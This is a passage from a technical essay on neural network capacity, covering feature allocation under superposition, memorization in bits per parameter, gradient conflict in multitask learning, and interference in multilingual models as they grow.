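(In the worker's model, $C_i$ stood for a marginal cost.) The numerator depends only on the length of the feature's own direction, and the denominator adds its overlap with every other feature. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and one the network ignores has a capacity of 0. Two features with equally long, opposite directions each have a capacity of 1/2, and five features arranged in a regular pentagon each have 2/5. We can therefore read $C_i$ as the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies.

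These fractions cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions $D$:

$$\sum_i C_i \leq D$$

The pentagon reaches this limit, since five times 2/5 is 2. Training lowers the loss $L$, so the best allocation is the one that minimizes $L$ within the limit. Scherlis and colleagues assume that extra capacity for a feature never increases the loss and that some set of directions can achieve every allocation within the limits. If $\mu$ is the shadow price of capacity, the best allocation satisfies

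$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} \;\begin{cases} \leq \mu & \text{if } C_i = 0 \\ = \mu & \text{if } 0 < C_i < 1 \\ \geq \mu & \text{if } C_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

The left side is the marginal loss reduction, the amount by which the loss would fall with a little more capacity for feature $i$. It must be the same for all partly represented features, because otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. The network gives no capacity to a feature whose marginal loss reduction is below this shared value even at zero capacity. It gives a whole dimension to a feature whose marginal loss reduction is still at least this value at full capacity.

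The same budget rule applies here, with dimensions as the budget, so a feature can lose room because another has become more important. Unlike the worker's marginal cost, the shadow price of a dimension comes entirely from the limit. A worker with unlimited time would still find the work tiring, but the shadow price would be zero in a network with more dimensions than features. The network has no preferences that could add to this price or offset it, and the loss determines each feature's importance.

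### Two features in one dimension

Scherlis and colleagues work out the allocation for a small network whose target is

$$y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$$

where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network computes the same kind of sum from a smaller number of dimensions, and the loss is the squared error. When the features are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the expected loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i (n_i - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

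Here $n_i$ is the squared length of $W_i$, which measures how strongly the network responds to feature $i$. The first term penalizes responding too strongly or too weakly. The second penalizes interference, which makes the network respond to combinations of features that do not affect the right answer.

The number $k$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. If a feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes values spread evenly over a range, a kurtosis of 5 means that it is present 36% of the time. The best allocation at that kurtosis is

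$$C_i = \frac{2v_i}{\theta} - 1$$

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The number $\theta$ adjusts until the capacities add up to $D$, and the shadow price is $2\theta^2$.

If two features with importances 1 and 0.8 share a single dimension, their capacities add up to 1 when $\theta$ is 1.2, so the first feature gets $2/1.2 - 1 = 0.67$ and the second gets $1.6/1.2 - 1 = 0.33$. If the second importance falls to 0.5, $\theta$ falls to 1, and the first feature gets the whole dimension. With two dimensions, both features have full capacity whether the second importance is 0.8 or 0.5.

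| Importance of feature 2 | Capacities with one dimension | Capacities with two dimensions | Loss that the second dimension removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 and 1 | 2.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 1 and 1 | 2.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 and 0.13 | 1 and 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.00 |

The match with the worker's problem is exact in this case. With one dimension, $(W_1 \cdot W_2)^2$ equals $n_1 n_2$, and the expected loss becomes, apart from a constant and a factor of 8,

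$$\tfrac{1}{2}(n_1^2 + n_2^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, n_1 n_2 - v_1 n_1 - v_2 n_2$$

A worker with the cost function $\tfrac{1}{2}(t_1^2 + t_2^2) + c\,t_1 t_2$ and returns $v_1$ and $v_2$ per unit of work would minimize the same expression with $c = 0.5$. That worker dropped the unmeasured task once pay for the measured task reached twice the motive for the unmeasured one. The network likewise drops feature 2 once feature 1 is twice as important.

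For other values of the kurtosis $k$, the rivalry is $c = 2/(k-1)$. At a kurtosis of 3, the rivalry is 1, as it is for a worker dividing hours between two duties, and the more important feature gets all the capacity. At a kurtosis of 41, which corresponds to features present about 4% of the time, the rivalry is only 0.05. Sparsity therefore weakens the rivalry between features that share a dimension. Adding a second dimension removes it, because the two features' directions can then be at right angles.

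The squared terms, however, represent the burden of effort in the worker's problem and error in the network's, where responding to a feature more strongly than $v_i$ makes the answer wrong. This limits what the model can show about unrewarded skills. The right answer ignores a feature with zero importance, so the network gives that feature no weight however many dimensions are free. Training that leaves a skill out of the reward does not penalize the skill in this way. The model describes competition between features that all count toward the loss, but unequally.

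### Does sharing mean that room is scarce?

Later research has kept the definition of $C_i$ but narrowed the conclusions drawn from it. Shi and colleagues point out that Elhage and colleagues had used the same quantity under another name, and that the bound on its sum holds for any set of directions. But $C_i$ measures only geometry and does not determine how accurately a later layer can read a feature or whether the network uses it. The precise allocation rule, including the role of kurtosis, applies only to the quadratic model with independent features. In a trained language model, nobody knows the full list of features, so researchers must estimate the directions before they can calculate capacities.

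Neurons that respond to several features are also weak evidence that a network is short of room. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Some neurons still responded to several features, because the random starting values had put those features together and training had not separated them.

How a network allocates neurons among features depends heavily on the loss, as a dispute about computing with shared neurons shows. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up had added an extra term to the target, and that the advantage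 disappeared without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network with squared error on a target without that term, and it handled half the features and ignored the others.

Raising the error to the fourth power instead, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, led the same 50 neurons to serve all 100 features about equally well, though the outputs were only about 0.81 times their proper size. Changing the loss ended the neglect of half the features without adding neurons, but left a small error on every feature. These experiments used tiny networks, but they are a reason not to attribute neglect to size alone.

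What limits a network depends on whether it has to store features or compute with them. If only a few features are present at a time, the width needed to represent them grows with the logarithm of the number of possible features, so a modest layer could represent an enormous number. Computing new features takes more width. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Adler and Shavit for networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. If such a network must be able to compute any task from certain families of logical tasks, its number of outputs can grow almost as fast as the square of its width, but no faster. The number of parameters also grows with the square of the width, so the number of parameters is the limit for these tasks.

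### How full are real models?

Researchers can measure how much a network stores in its parameters by training it on data whose information content they know exactly. The unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A birth city drawn at random from 200 cities takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They drew nearly all of these details at random, so a network could learn them only by memorizing them. They then calculated the minimum number of bits each trained network must have stored, based on its accuracy. Networks of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording, and about 1 bit per parameter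 when each fact appeared 100 times. Rounding every parameter to 8 bits did not reduce storage, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained networks on random sequences of tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. They measured how much the trained network shortened an encoding of the sequences. The total reduction rose as they added sequences and then levelled off, and they took its highest level as the network's capacity. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision did not increase storage.

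Work from the second half of 2026 gives similar or lower figures. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the capacity of an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained while the original model stays unchanged. An adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, and its true capacity may be higher. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Their sequences differed widely in frequency, and they counted a sequence as stored only if the network predicted at least 90% of it correctly.

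A result from October 2026 seems to contradict the idea that a network can store a fixed number of bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest network that could learn a set of random facts without error, tuning the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies had. The width a one-layer network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider network could hold many more.

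However, each person or place in their data had its own entry in the network's vocabulary table, so the table grew with the number of facts. For the largest dataset, of 49,920 facts, it contained 99% of the network's parameters. Counting every parameter gives 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger datasets, close to the figure from Allen-Zhu and Li. This mostly resolves the contradiction, at least for the very small networks they tested.

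These figures allow a rough estimate for a full-sized model. Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 16 to 29 billion bits, or 2 to 3.6 gigabytes. They put the training text at about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 to 3,500 times as much. The true ratio may be larger, since at about four characters per token the plain text would take up some 60 terabytes. The estimate also assumes that measurements on much smaller networks apply to this one. Even with a wide margin of error, the model could keep only a tiny part of its training text word for word.

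A network does not need to store all of its training text, because most text is predictable or repeats what other text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks amounts to less than 14 billion bits. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold that much, even if it is far too small to store its training text.

### Rare facts and general habits

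When a network cannot store everything, it keeps what appears most often. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the $k$-th most common sequence had a frequency proportional to $1/k$. Networks memorized the sequences roughly in order of frequency, and the number they memorized grew in proportion to their parameters. Doubling a network's parameters therefore let it memorize sequences about half as common as before. The allocation rule for width is similar, in that features below a certain importance get no room and this threshold falls as room grows.

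Less useful material can also push out useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text, so that one token in eight came from the useful part. When training presented each useful fact 100 times, the network stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. With 1,000 presentations, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Adding a marker to the start of each useful passage reduced the factor of 20 to 2 without enlarging the network, so part of the shortage came from how training had used the available room.

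*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested full-sized models on 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to very obscure ones. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models showed no statistically detectable improvement over older ones of the same size, whereas other research had found that the number of parameters needed for a given score on standard benchmarks was halving about every three and a half months. Li argues that better training can compress a skill such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but cannot compress a fact that can't be inferred from others. For example, specifying the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits, even if the year is known to fall between 1500 and 2025. The models came from many companies and differed in training data as well as size, but the pattern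 fits the controlled experiments.

A general habit, such as checking one's work, is useful on a great many problems, so if the training signal rewards it at all, it affects the loss far more often than any single rare fact. A network can also store the habit once, as a rule, and apply it everywhere, while a million unrelated facts need a million entries. None of these studies measured how many bits such a habit takes up, but it would have to be extraordinarily complicated to fill a noticeable part of the 16 billion bits that an 8-billion-parameter model can hold on the lower estimate.

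Basareh and colleagues provide some evidence that networks need less room for facts linked by a rule. Some of their datasets contained such rules, for example that if one person is another's sibling, the reverse is also true. Networks needed less width to learn these datasets than to learn the same number of unrelated facts, but only when the training settings were thoroughly tuned. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the networks needed as much width as for unrelated facts, so training may fail to produce a compact solution even when one exists.

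A shortage of room may even favour general habits. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on ordinary text, the networks memorized individual passages until they ran out of room. When trained on more text than they could memorize, they retained less about particular passages and became better at predicting new text. Morris and colleagues suggest one possible reason: a full network has to reuse the same information for many passages, which leads it to general patterns.

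If lack of storage were the main cause of neglect, we would expect a growing network to recover rare facts first, in order of how often they appear in training. The loss of a general habit like checking would need a different explanation, such as damage from training on another task.

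## Does gradient conflict show that tasks compete for room?

Training on one task can damage performance on another even when the network has spare capacity. Researchers often look for this damage in the gradients, the lists of slopes that training follows. Gradients that push the same parameters in opposite directions can make two tasks appear to compete for those parameters even when the network is large enough for both, because the conflict may last only until training finds a solution that suits both tasks.

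### How a step on one task affects another

Let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the gradients of two tasks' losses, $L_i$ and $L_j$, with respect to the parameters $\theta$ that the tasks share. A training step on task $i$ alone changes the parameters by $-\eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step, the change in task $j$'s loss is the slope of that loss times the change in the parameters:

$$L_j(\theta - \eta g_i) - L_j(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

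The dot product $g_i \cdot g_j$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, practice on task $i$ also improves task $j$. If it is negative, task $j$ gets worse. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients gives their cosine,

$$\cos\phi_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, defined two gradients as conflicting when their cosine is negative, and later work has largely kept this definition.

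Multitask training usually follows the sum of the gradients. With two tasks, a small step then changes task 1's loss by about

$$-\eta\left(\|g_1\|^2 + g_1 \cdot g_2\right)$$

so task 1 gets worse only if the cosine is below $-\|g_1\|/\|g_2\|$. If the gradients are equally long, this cannot happen. A cosine of −0.9 slows each task to a tenth of the progress it would make alone, but both still improve. If task 2's gradient is ten times as long, any cosine below −0.1 makes task 1 worse.

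Yu and colleagues wrote that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own". They expected conflict to cause harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature. With high curvature, a step helps the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and hurts the other task more.

### Three small cases

Whether a gradient conflict reflects a lack of room depends on which losses the network can reach at any parameter setting. A setting is Pareto optimal if no other setting improves one task without making another worse. The losses at all such settings form the **Pareto front**. If one setting is best for every task, the front is a single point and the tasks do not trade off. Three networks small enough to solve by hand show how loosely the cosine between task gradients is related to whether the tasks trade off.

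Consider a network with one parameter, $\theta$, that outputs $\theta$ on both tasks. The target is +1 on task 1 and −1 on task 2, so the squared errors are $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$. With equal weights, the best value is $\theta = 0$, which leaves a loss of 1 on each task. Putting 80% of the weight on task 1 moves the best $\theta$ to 0.6, which lowers task 1's loss to 0.16 and raises task 2's to 2.56. The tasks compete as they do in the economic model, with weights in place of pay. The cosine between their gradients is −1 anywhere between $\theta = -1$ and $\theta = +1$. But if training starts at $\theta = 3$, both losses initially fall as $\theta$ decreases, so the cosine there is +1 even though no value of $\theta$ fits both targets.

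Adding a parameter $\varphi$ with opposite signs on the two tasks makes the output $\theta + \varphi$ on task 1 and $\theta - \varphi$ on task 2. The gradients are then multiples of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are at right angles, and both losses reach zero at $\theta = 0$, $\varphi = 1$. The extra parameter helps only because the network's input identifies the task. If both tasks had identical inputs but required opposite answers, no number of parameters would help.

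In the last example, the network has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and the tasks' inputs overlap. Task 1 has the input $(1, 0)$ and task 2 has the input $(-0.6, 0.8)$, so the outputs are $a$ and $-0.6a + 0.8b$. Both targets are 1. With both parameters at zero, the gradients are $(-2, 0)$ and $(1.2, -1.6)$, and their cosine is −0.6. Yet $a = 1$, $b = 2$ solves both tasks exactly. Training on the sum of the losses moves in a straight line to this solution, and the cosine stays at −0.6 throughout. The conflict only slows training. With a step size of 0.1, joint training needs 28 steps to bring each loss below 0.01, while either task alone needs 11.

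| Network | Cosine of the gradients | Losses at the best equal compromise |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter, $\theta$ at 0.5 | −1 | 1 and 1 |
| One parameter, $\theta$ at 3 | +1 | 1 and 1 |
| Two parameters that tell the tasks apart | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Two parameters, overlapping inputs | −0.6 | 0 and 0 |

The example with overlapping inputs also shows that training can damage an unrewarded skill even when the network has room for both tasks. Suppose the network starts at $a = 0$, $b = 1.25$, where it already does task 2 perfectly, and then trains on task 1 alone. Training raises $a$ to 1 and leaves $b$ unchanged, so task 2's loss rises from 0 to 0.36. A setting that solves both tasks still exists, but training on task 1 alone doesn't lead to it. Measuring gradient conflict at the start would not reveal this risk, because task 2's gradient is zero there and its cosine with task 1's gradient is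 undefined.

### Changing the update

In the early 2020s, researchers tried to improve multitask training by removing conflicts from the update. Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, checks each pair of tasks. If their cosine is negative, it removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$$

It then adds up the altered gradients. With the overlapping inputs, the result points in the same direction as the ordinary update but is 1.6 times as long. Training therefore takes 17 steps instead of 28, as it would with ordinary updates and a 60% larger step size.

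In the one-parameter network, PCGrad reduces both gradients to zero whenever the parameter is between −1 and +1, so training stops at that value. Yu and colleagues proved that, for two tasks with bowl-shaped losses, PCGrad reaches either the lowest total loss or a point where the cosine between the two gradients is exactly −1. They argued that the second outcome is unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy.

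Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, wanted a method that would not stop at an arbitrary compromise. Their method, CAGrad, looks near the average gradient $g_0$ for the update $d$ that does the most for the worst-off task:

$$\max_{d}\; \min_i\; g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \leq c\,\|g_0\|$$

Setting $c$ to 0 gives ordinary training. For any $c$ below 1, the method still converges to a point where the average loss is flat. In the one-parameter network, it moves to $\theta = 0$ more slowly than ordinary training does. Neither method can bring the sum of that network's two losses below 2, because changing the update does not change which losses are possible.

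Both papers reported better results than ordinary training, and PCGrad gained more than 30 percentage points in some reinforcement learning tasks. Two studies from 2022 attributed much of the apparent advantage of such methods to weak comparisons.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate from English into French and one other language. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which amounts to giving the tasks fixed weights, and plotted the trade-off between the two languages. PCGrad and the other multi-task methods they tried did no better than this curve. Choosing the learning rate from a coarse grid also caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed, so a poorly tuned baseline could easily make a new method look good.

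French and Chinese traded off in these models, and no choice of update removed the trade-off. Making the network deeper improved both. French and Romanian also traded off in training loss, but on new sentences the same mix of examples was best for both languages. Romanian had only about 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French, so its results on new sentences depended mainly on avoiding overfitting.

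Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar conclusion using equal rather than tuned weights for the losses, along with standard precautions against overfitting, such as stopping training early. No special method consistently beat this on image recognition or reinforcement learning. They suggested that the special methods had helped mainly by reducing overfitting. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) then found that gradient conflict did not correlate well with performance. Removing conflict therefore does not reliably improve multitask results, although tasks may still compete for capacity.

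### A shared layer with room for every task

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, made the role of capacity precise for a simple network. It has $k$ tasks, each of which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. A shared layer $B$ reduces the inputs to $r$ numbers, and each task has its own output layer $A_i$ that combines them. If $\theta_i$ is the best set of weights for task $i$ on its own, their Proposition 1 states that whenever $r \geq k$ there is a best joint solution with

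$$B A_i = \theta_i \quad \text{for every task } i$$

Each task needs only one number from the shared layer, its own weighted sum. A layer with at least $k$ outputs can compute a separate sum for each of the $k$ tasks, so each task ends up with the solution it would have reached alone, with no positive or negative transfer between tasks.

With a single shared output, all the tasks have to use the same weighted sum, apart from scaling. A task with few examples can benefit from another task's data if their ideal weights are similar, but the tasks interfere if those weights differ. Even tasks with similar ideal weights can interfere if their inputs vary in different directions, because shared weights that work well on one task's inputs may work poorly on the other's.

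Limited room can therefore be useful as well as harmful, as Wu, Zhang and Ré found with six text-classification tasks. Separate networks performed best with widths that added up to 1,205, and averaged 82.6% accuracy. A shared network performed best with a width of only 100 and averaged 85.1%. With the shared network, accuracy on film reviews rose from 76.4% to 96.0%, while accuracy at classifying questions by type fell from 85.7% to 78.7%. A worker's effort cost has no comparable benefit, since the worker learns nothing about one duty from being tired of another.

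*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) describes the same boundary in terms of the Pareto front. In a wide enough network, the front shrinks to a single point, which any positive task weights reach. Competition begins when a linear network's shared layer has fewer dimensions than there are tasks. This supports the idea that neglect of a task should fade as the network grows, but only for tasks that count toward the loss.

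### Does conflict predict worse results?

Negative transfer means that adding other tasks or data (the source) makes a model worse at the task of interest (the target). *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) measures it as the error with the source data minus the error of the same method without it. The survey lists four possible causes, none of which is a shortage of model capacity: the transfer method, poor source data, poor target data, and differences between the source and target data.

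If gradient conflict is a good sign that tasks compete for room, it should at least predict which tasks do worse when trained together. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022) tested this in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, using T5, a pretrained language model, on two collections of language tasks. Some versions of the model had a separate output part for each task, and others shared every parameter. The tasks' gradient directions conflicted to a similar degree in both. Gradient lengths differed more between versions, but this was "rarely predictive of negative transfer".

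In one comparison, they removed the short prompts that told the fully shared model which task it was doing. These prompts resemble the extra parameter that tells tasks apart. Without them, the gradients conflicted slightly less toward the end of training, but the score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 68.5 to 51.0. The prompts made the tasks easier to combine even though they slightly increased the measured conflict.

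In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024), the same researchers varied the gradient conflict for each image-recognition task, such as telling kinds of fish apart, by training it alongside different sets of other tasks. More conflict went with worse optimization, including solutions where a small change in the parameters raised the loss sharply. But conflict had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. The fish task did best on new images when trained with the tasks whose combined gradient agreed least with its own.

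Another of their experiments shows that a partner task can hurt performance even when the network has enough room. A network learned to classify pictures of clothing alongside a second clothing task. Its accuracy on new pictures improved when the second task had correct labels and fell when those labels were randomly shuffled. Both differences appeared early in training, when the loss was more than 1,000 times its final value of about 0.0001. A final loss that low means the network had enough room for its training pictures, so the harm must have come from what it learned.

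Negative transfer can also occur with no measurable conflict. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) trained networks to predict an alloy's hardness and electrical resistivity. The average cosine between the two tasks' gradients was −0.0002, with a standard deviation of 0.028. The paper interprets the negative sign as slight conflict, but a value this small is indistinguishable from zero. Yet the network explained 87% of the variation in hardness when resistivity examples outnumbered hardness examples by about 6 to 1, and only 76% when the ratio was 31 to 1. Imbalance in the data is a more likely cause than opposing gradients.

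Some conflict may also come from how researchers measure it. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) argues that the cosine between two tasks' gradients reveals how the tasks are related only if their training examples overlap by more than about 30%. Below that, the gradients may differ because the inputs do. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) points out that gradients from two examples of the same task can conflict too. On a set of street scenes, alignment between tasks varied no more than alignment between different images within one task. Such conflict doesn't by itself show that the network is too small.

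Conflicts also seem to be uncommon in large language models. *PiKE* (2025) reports that in large-scale training the gradients of different tasks are usually aligned or nearly at right angles. Geometry may partly explain this, since two random directions in $n$ dimensions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 with 100 parameters and 0.001 with a million. In line with this, *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.10 between the gradients for ordinary text and an added task in a model with 20 million parameters, and practically zero in one with a billion.

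### When a shared representation is not enough

*The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of training as well as the gradients. It used four tasks with four-bit inputs. Task $a_1$ is to copy bit 1, and task $a_2$ is to decide whether bits 1 and 2 differ. Tasks $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the same for bits 3 and 4. For each pairing of an $a$ task with a $b$ task, Wu, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network with one shared layer, 100 times at every width from 1 to 20 neurons.

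They scored each answer +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. Let $E_{ij}$ be the average product of the two scores when a network does tasks $a_i$ and $b_j$. They combined the four averages as

$$S = E_{11} + E_{12} + E_{21} - E_{22}$$

The formula comes from Bell's theorem in physics, where it tests whether hidden properties of particles could explain a set of measurements, but the networks involve no quantum effects. Suppose a task's right and wrong answers, $A_i$ or $B_j$, are the same whichever partner it has. For any one input, the sum is then $A_1(B_1 + B_2) + A_2(B_1 - B_2)$. One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so $S$ cannot exceed 2. A higher value means that some task's answers depend on its partner.

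With three neurons, $S$ averaged 2.31. The pairings that included a copying task averaged 0.91 to 1.00, but the pairing of $a_2$ with $b_2$ averaged only 0.53. With seven or more neurons, every run solved every task and $S$ was 2. These tasks use different bits, so they competed only because they shared a small layer.

Even here, a lack of room doesn't explain every failure. With four neurons, 53% of runs reached a loss near zero, so four are enough, and the other 47% must have failed because of training. The gradients can't be used to tell these two causes apart. Their average cosine was most negative at three neurons, about −0.81, and generally moved closer to zero as the layer grew, but it was still negative in networks that solved everything, as it was with the overlapping inputs.

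Wu, Zhao and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They left the model unchanged and trained small adapters on mathematics, reading and logic tasks. $S$ was about 2.05 for two small adapter sizes and returned to 2.00 for larger ones. These results, from three runs per size, are evidence about room in the adapters, and the model itself may have had room to spare. $S$ can also exceed 2 if training finds different solutions for a task depending on which tasks it is trained with, and tasks may be incompatible even when $S$ is 2 or less.

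Gradient conflicts can become more common even as interference disappears. In BERT, a smaller language model, the gradients of commonsense and mathematics questions conflicted more often as the adapter grew, even though performance improved. Wu, Zhao and colleagues explain that the cosines between the gradients started out positive and moved toward zero, so more of them fell slightly below it. If the tasks were completely unrelated, we would expect about half of the cosines to be negative.

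### Testing for a shortage of room

A negative cosine between two tasks' gradients shows that, at the network's current parameters, a small step that improves one task would make the other worse. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026), a study of learning in simulated electrical circuits, calls gradient overlap a "local diagnostic". Gradient conflict measured during the reinforcement learning of language models is local in the same way.

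The tasks' gradients at the end of training are somewhat more informative. In the one-parameter network, they are still large and cancel each other out, whereas in the example with overlapping inputs, both shrink to zero. But gradients can also cancel because training has stopped at a poor solution, or because the tasks require contradictory answers to the same input.

To show that tasks compete for room, researchers would have to vary the size of the network. They could train networks of several sizes on the same tasks, with several sets of task weights and careful tuning at each size. If extra weight on one task raises another's training loss in small networks but not in large ones, capacity is the likely cause. A skill that the reward leaves out has no weight to vary, so researchers would instead have to measure it before and after training at each size, and check that the larger networks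 had learned the rewarded task as well as the smaller ones.

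## Does interference shrink as models grow?

Much of the evidence on whether larger networks reduce interference comes from multilingual models. Each language is a separate task with its own training text and score, so researchers can add languages one at a time and compare the results with a baseline model trained on one language alone. Adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at each of them, which researchers call the "curse of multilinguality".

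### Translation models of four sizes

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, trained models to translate from English into other languages. For each language, they compared the loss on new sentences of a model trained on that language alone with the loss of a shared model of the same size:

$$I = \frac{L_{\text{alone}} - L_{\text{shared}}}{L_{\text{alone}}}$$

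A negative $I$ means interference, and a positive $I$ means that the other languages helped.

The main experiment focused on Spanish, with 15.2 million sentence pairs, and added French, Czech, Russian and Chinese in amounts from an eighth to eight times the Spanish data. When Spanish made up a fifth of about 75 million pairs, interference was severe in models with 11 million and 44 million parameters but absent in a model with 176 million. In a model with 704 million parameters, the other languages clearly improved Spanish translation. With the full Spanish data, the number of other languages and their similarity to Spanish made little difference, while the amount of other data mattered much more.

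The amount of training data also mattered, however. The 176-million-parameter model with 15.2 million Spanish pairs and the 44-million-parameter model with 3.8 million both had about 12 parameters per Spanish pair. As the share of other data grew, both went from benefit to interference at the same point. A developer who makes a model four times as large and trains it on four times as much data may therefore not reduce interference. Some interference did return when Shaham and colleagues trained on all 188 million pairs they had, in 15 languages. The 176-million model then translated into Spanish slightly worse than a model trained for Spanish alone, while the 704-million model still did slightly better.

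They also varied the task weights at each model size, which tests more directly whether tasks compete. A language with $D$ sentence pairs received a share of training proportional to $D^{1/T}$. $T = 1$ keeps the natural proportions, and a higher $T$ gives rare languages more. Raising $T$ from 1 to 5 increases the share of Gujarati, the rarest, from 0.08% to 3.5% and cuts the combined share of the four most common languages (Czech, French, Russian and Chinese) from 83% to 42%. The table gives the average score for those four on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

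| Parameters | Separate models | Shared model, $T = 1$ | Shared model, $T = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 26.6 | 22.5 | 20.3 |
| 44 million | 29.4 | 26.9 | 25.5 |
| 176 million | 30.7 | 29.8 | 28.4 |
| 704 million | 30.5 | 31.2 | 29.6 |

At natural proportions, sharing lowered these languages' scores by 4.1 points in the smallest model and raised them by 0.7 in the largest. But shifting weight toward the rare languages still lowered these scores by 1.6 points in the largest model, at least as much as at 44 million parameters. So a larger model removed the overall harm from sharing but not the trade-off between tasks.

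The remaining trade-off may come from limited training time rather than limited capacity. Every model trained for at most 100,000 steps, so at $T = 5$ the four common languages got about half as much training. The training mix divides this limited time among the tasks, which could produce the same neglect as limited capacity, but adding parameters would not relax the limit on training time.

### What another language costs

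Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the cost of adding languages in general language models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 50 languages in equal shares. They described the loss on each language by

$$L = L_\infty + A\,K^{\phi} N^{-\alpha} + B\,K^{\psi} D_t^{-\beta}$$

where $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D_t$ the amount of training text in the language. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the loss due to limited size and the third is the loss due to limited text. The formula explained more than 80% of the variation in loss for each of the eight languages they fitted.

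They estimated $\phi$ at 0.11 and $\psi$ at −0.04. Going from one language to four therefore multiplies the size term by $4^{0.11}$, or 1.16, and the text term by $4^{-0.04}$, or 0.95. The languages compete mildly for parameters, but each needs less text of its own because it benefits from the others.

A developer can add languages without making any of them worse by restoring each term to its old value. Multiplying the number of languages by $r$ then requires multiplying the parameters by $r^{\phi/\alpha}$ and the total text by $r^{1+\psi/\beta}$. Four times as many languages need 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text, which is 32% less text per language. Training takes about 3.8 times the computation, nearly as much as training four separate models of the original size, but those four models would have four times the parameters rather than 1.4 times. Most of what a model needs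 for one language must therefore be useful for the others too.

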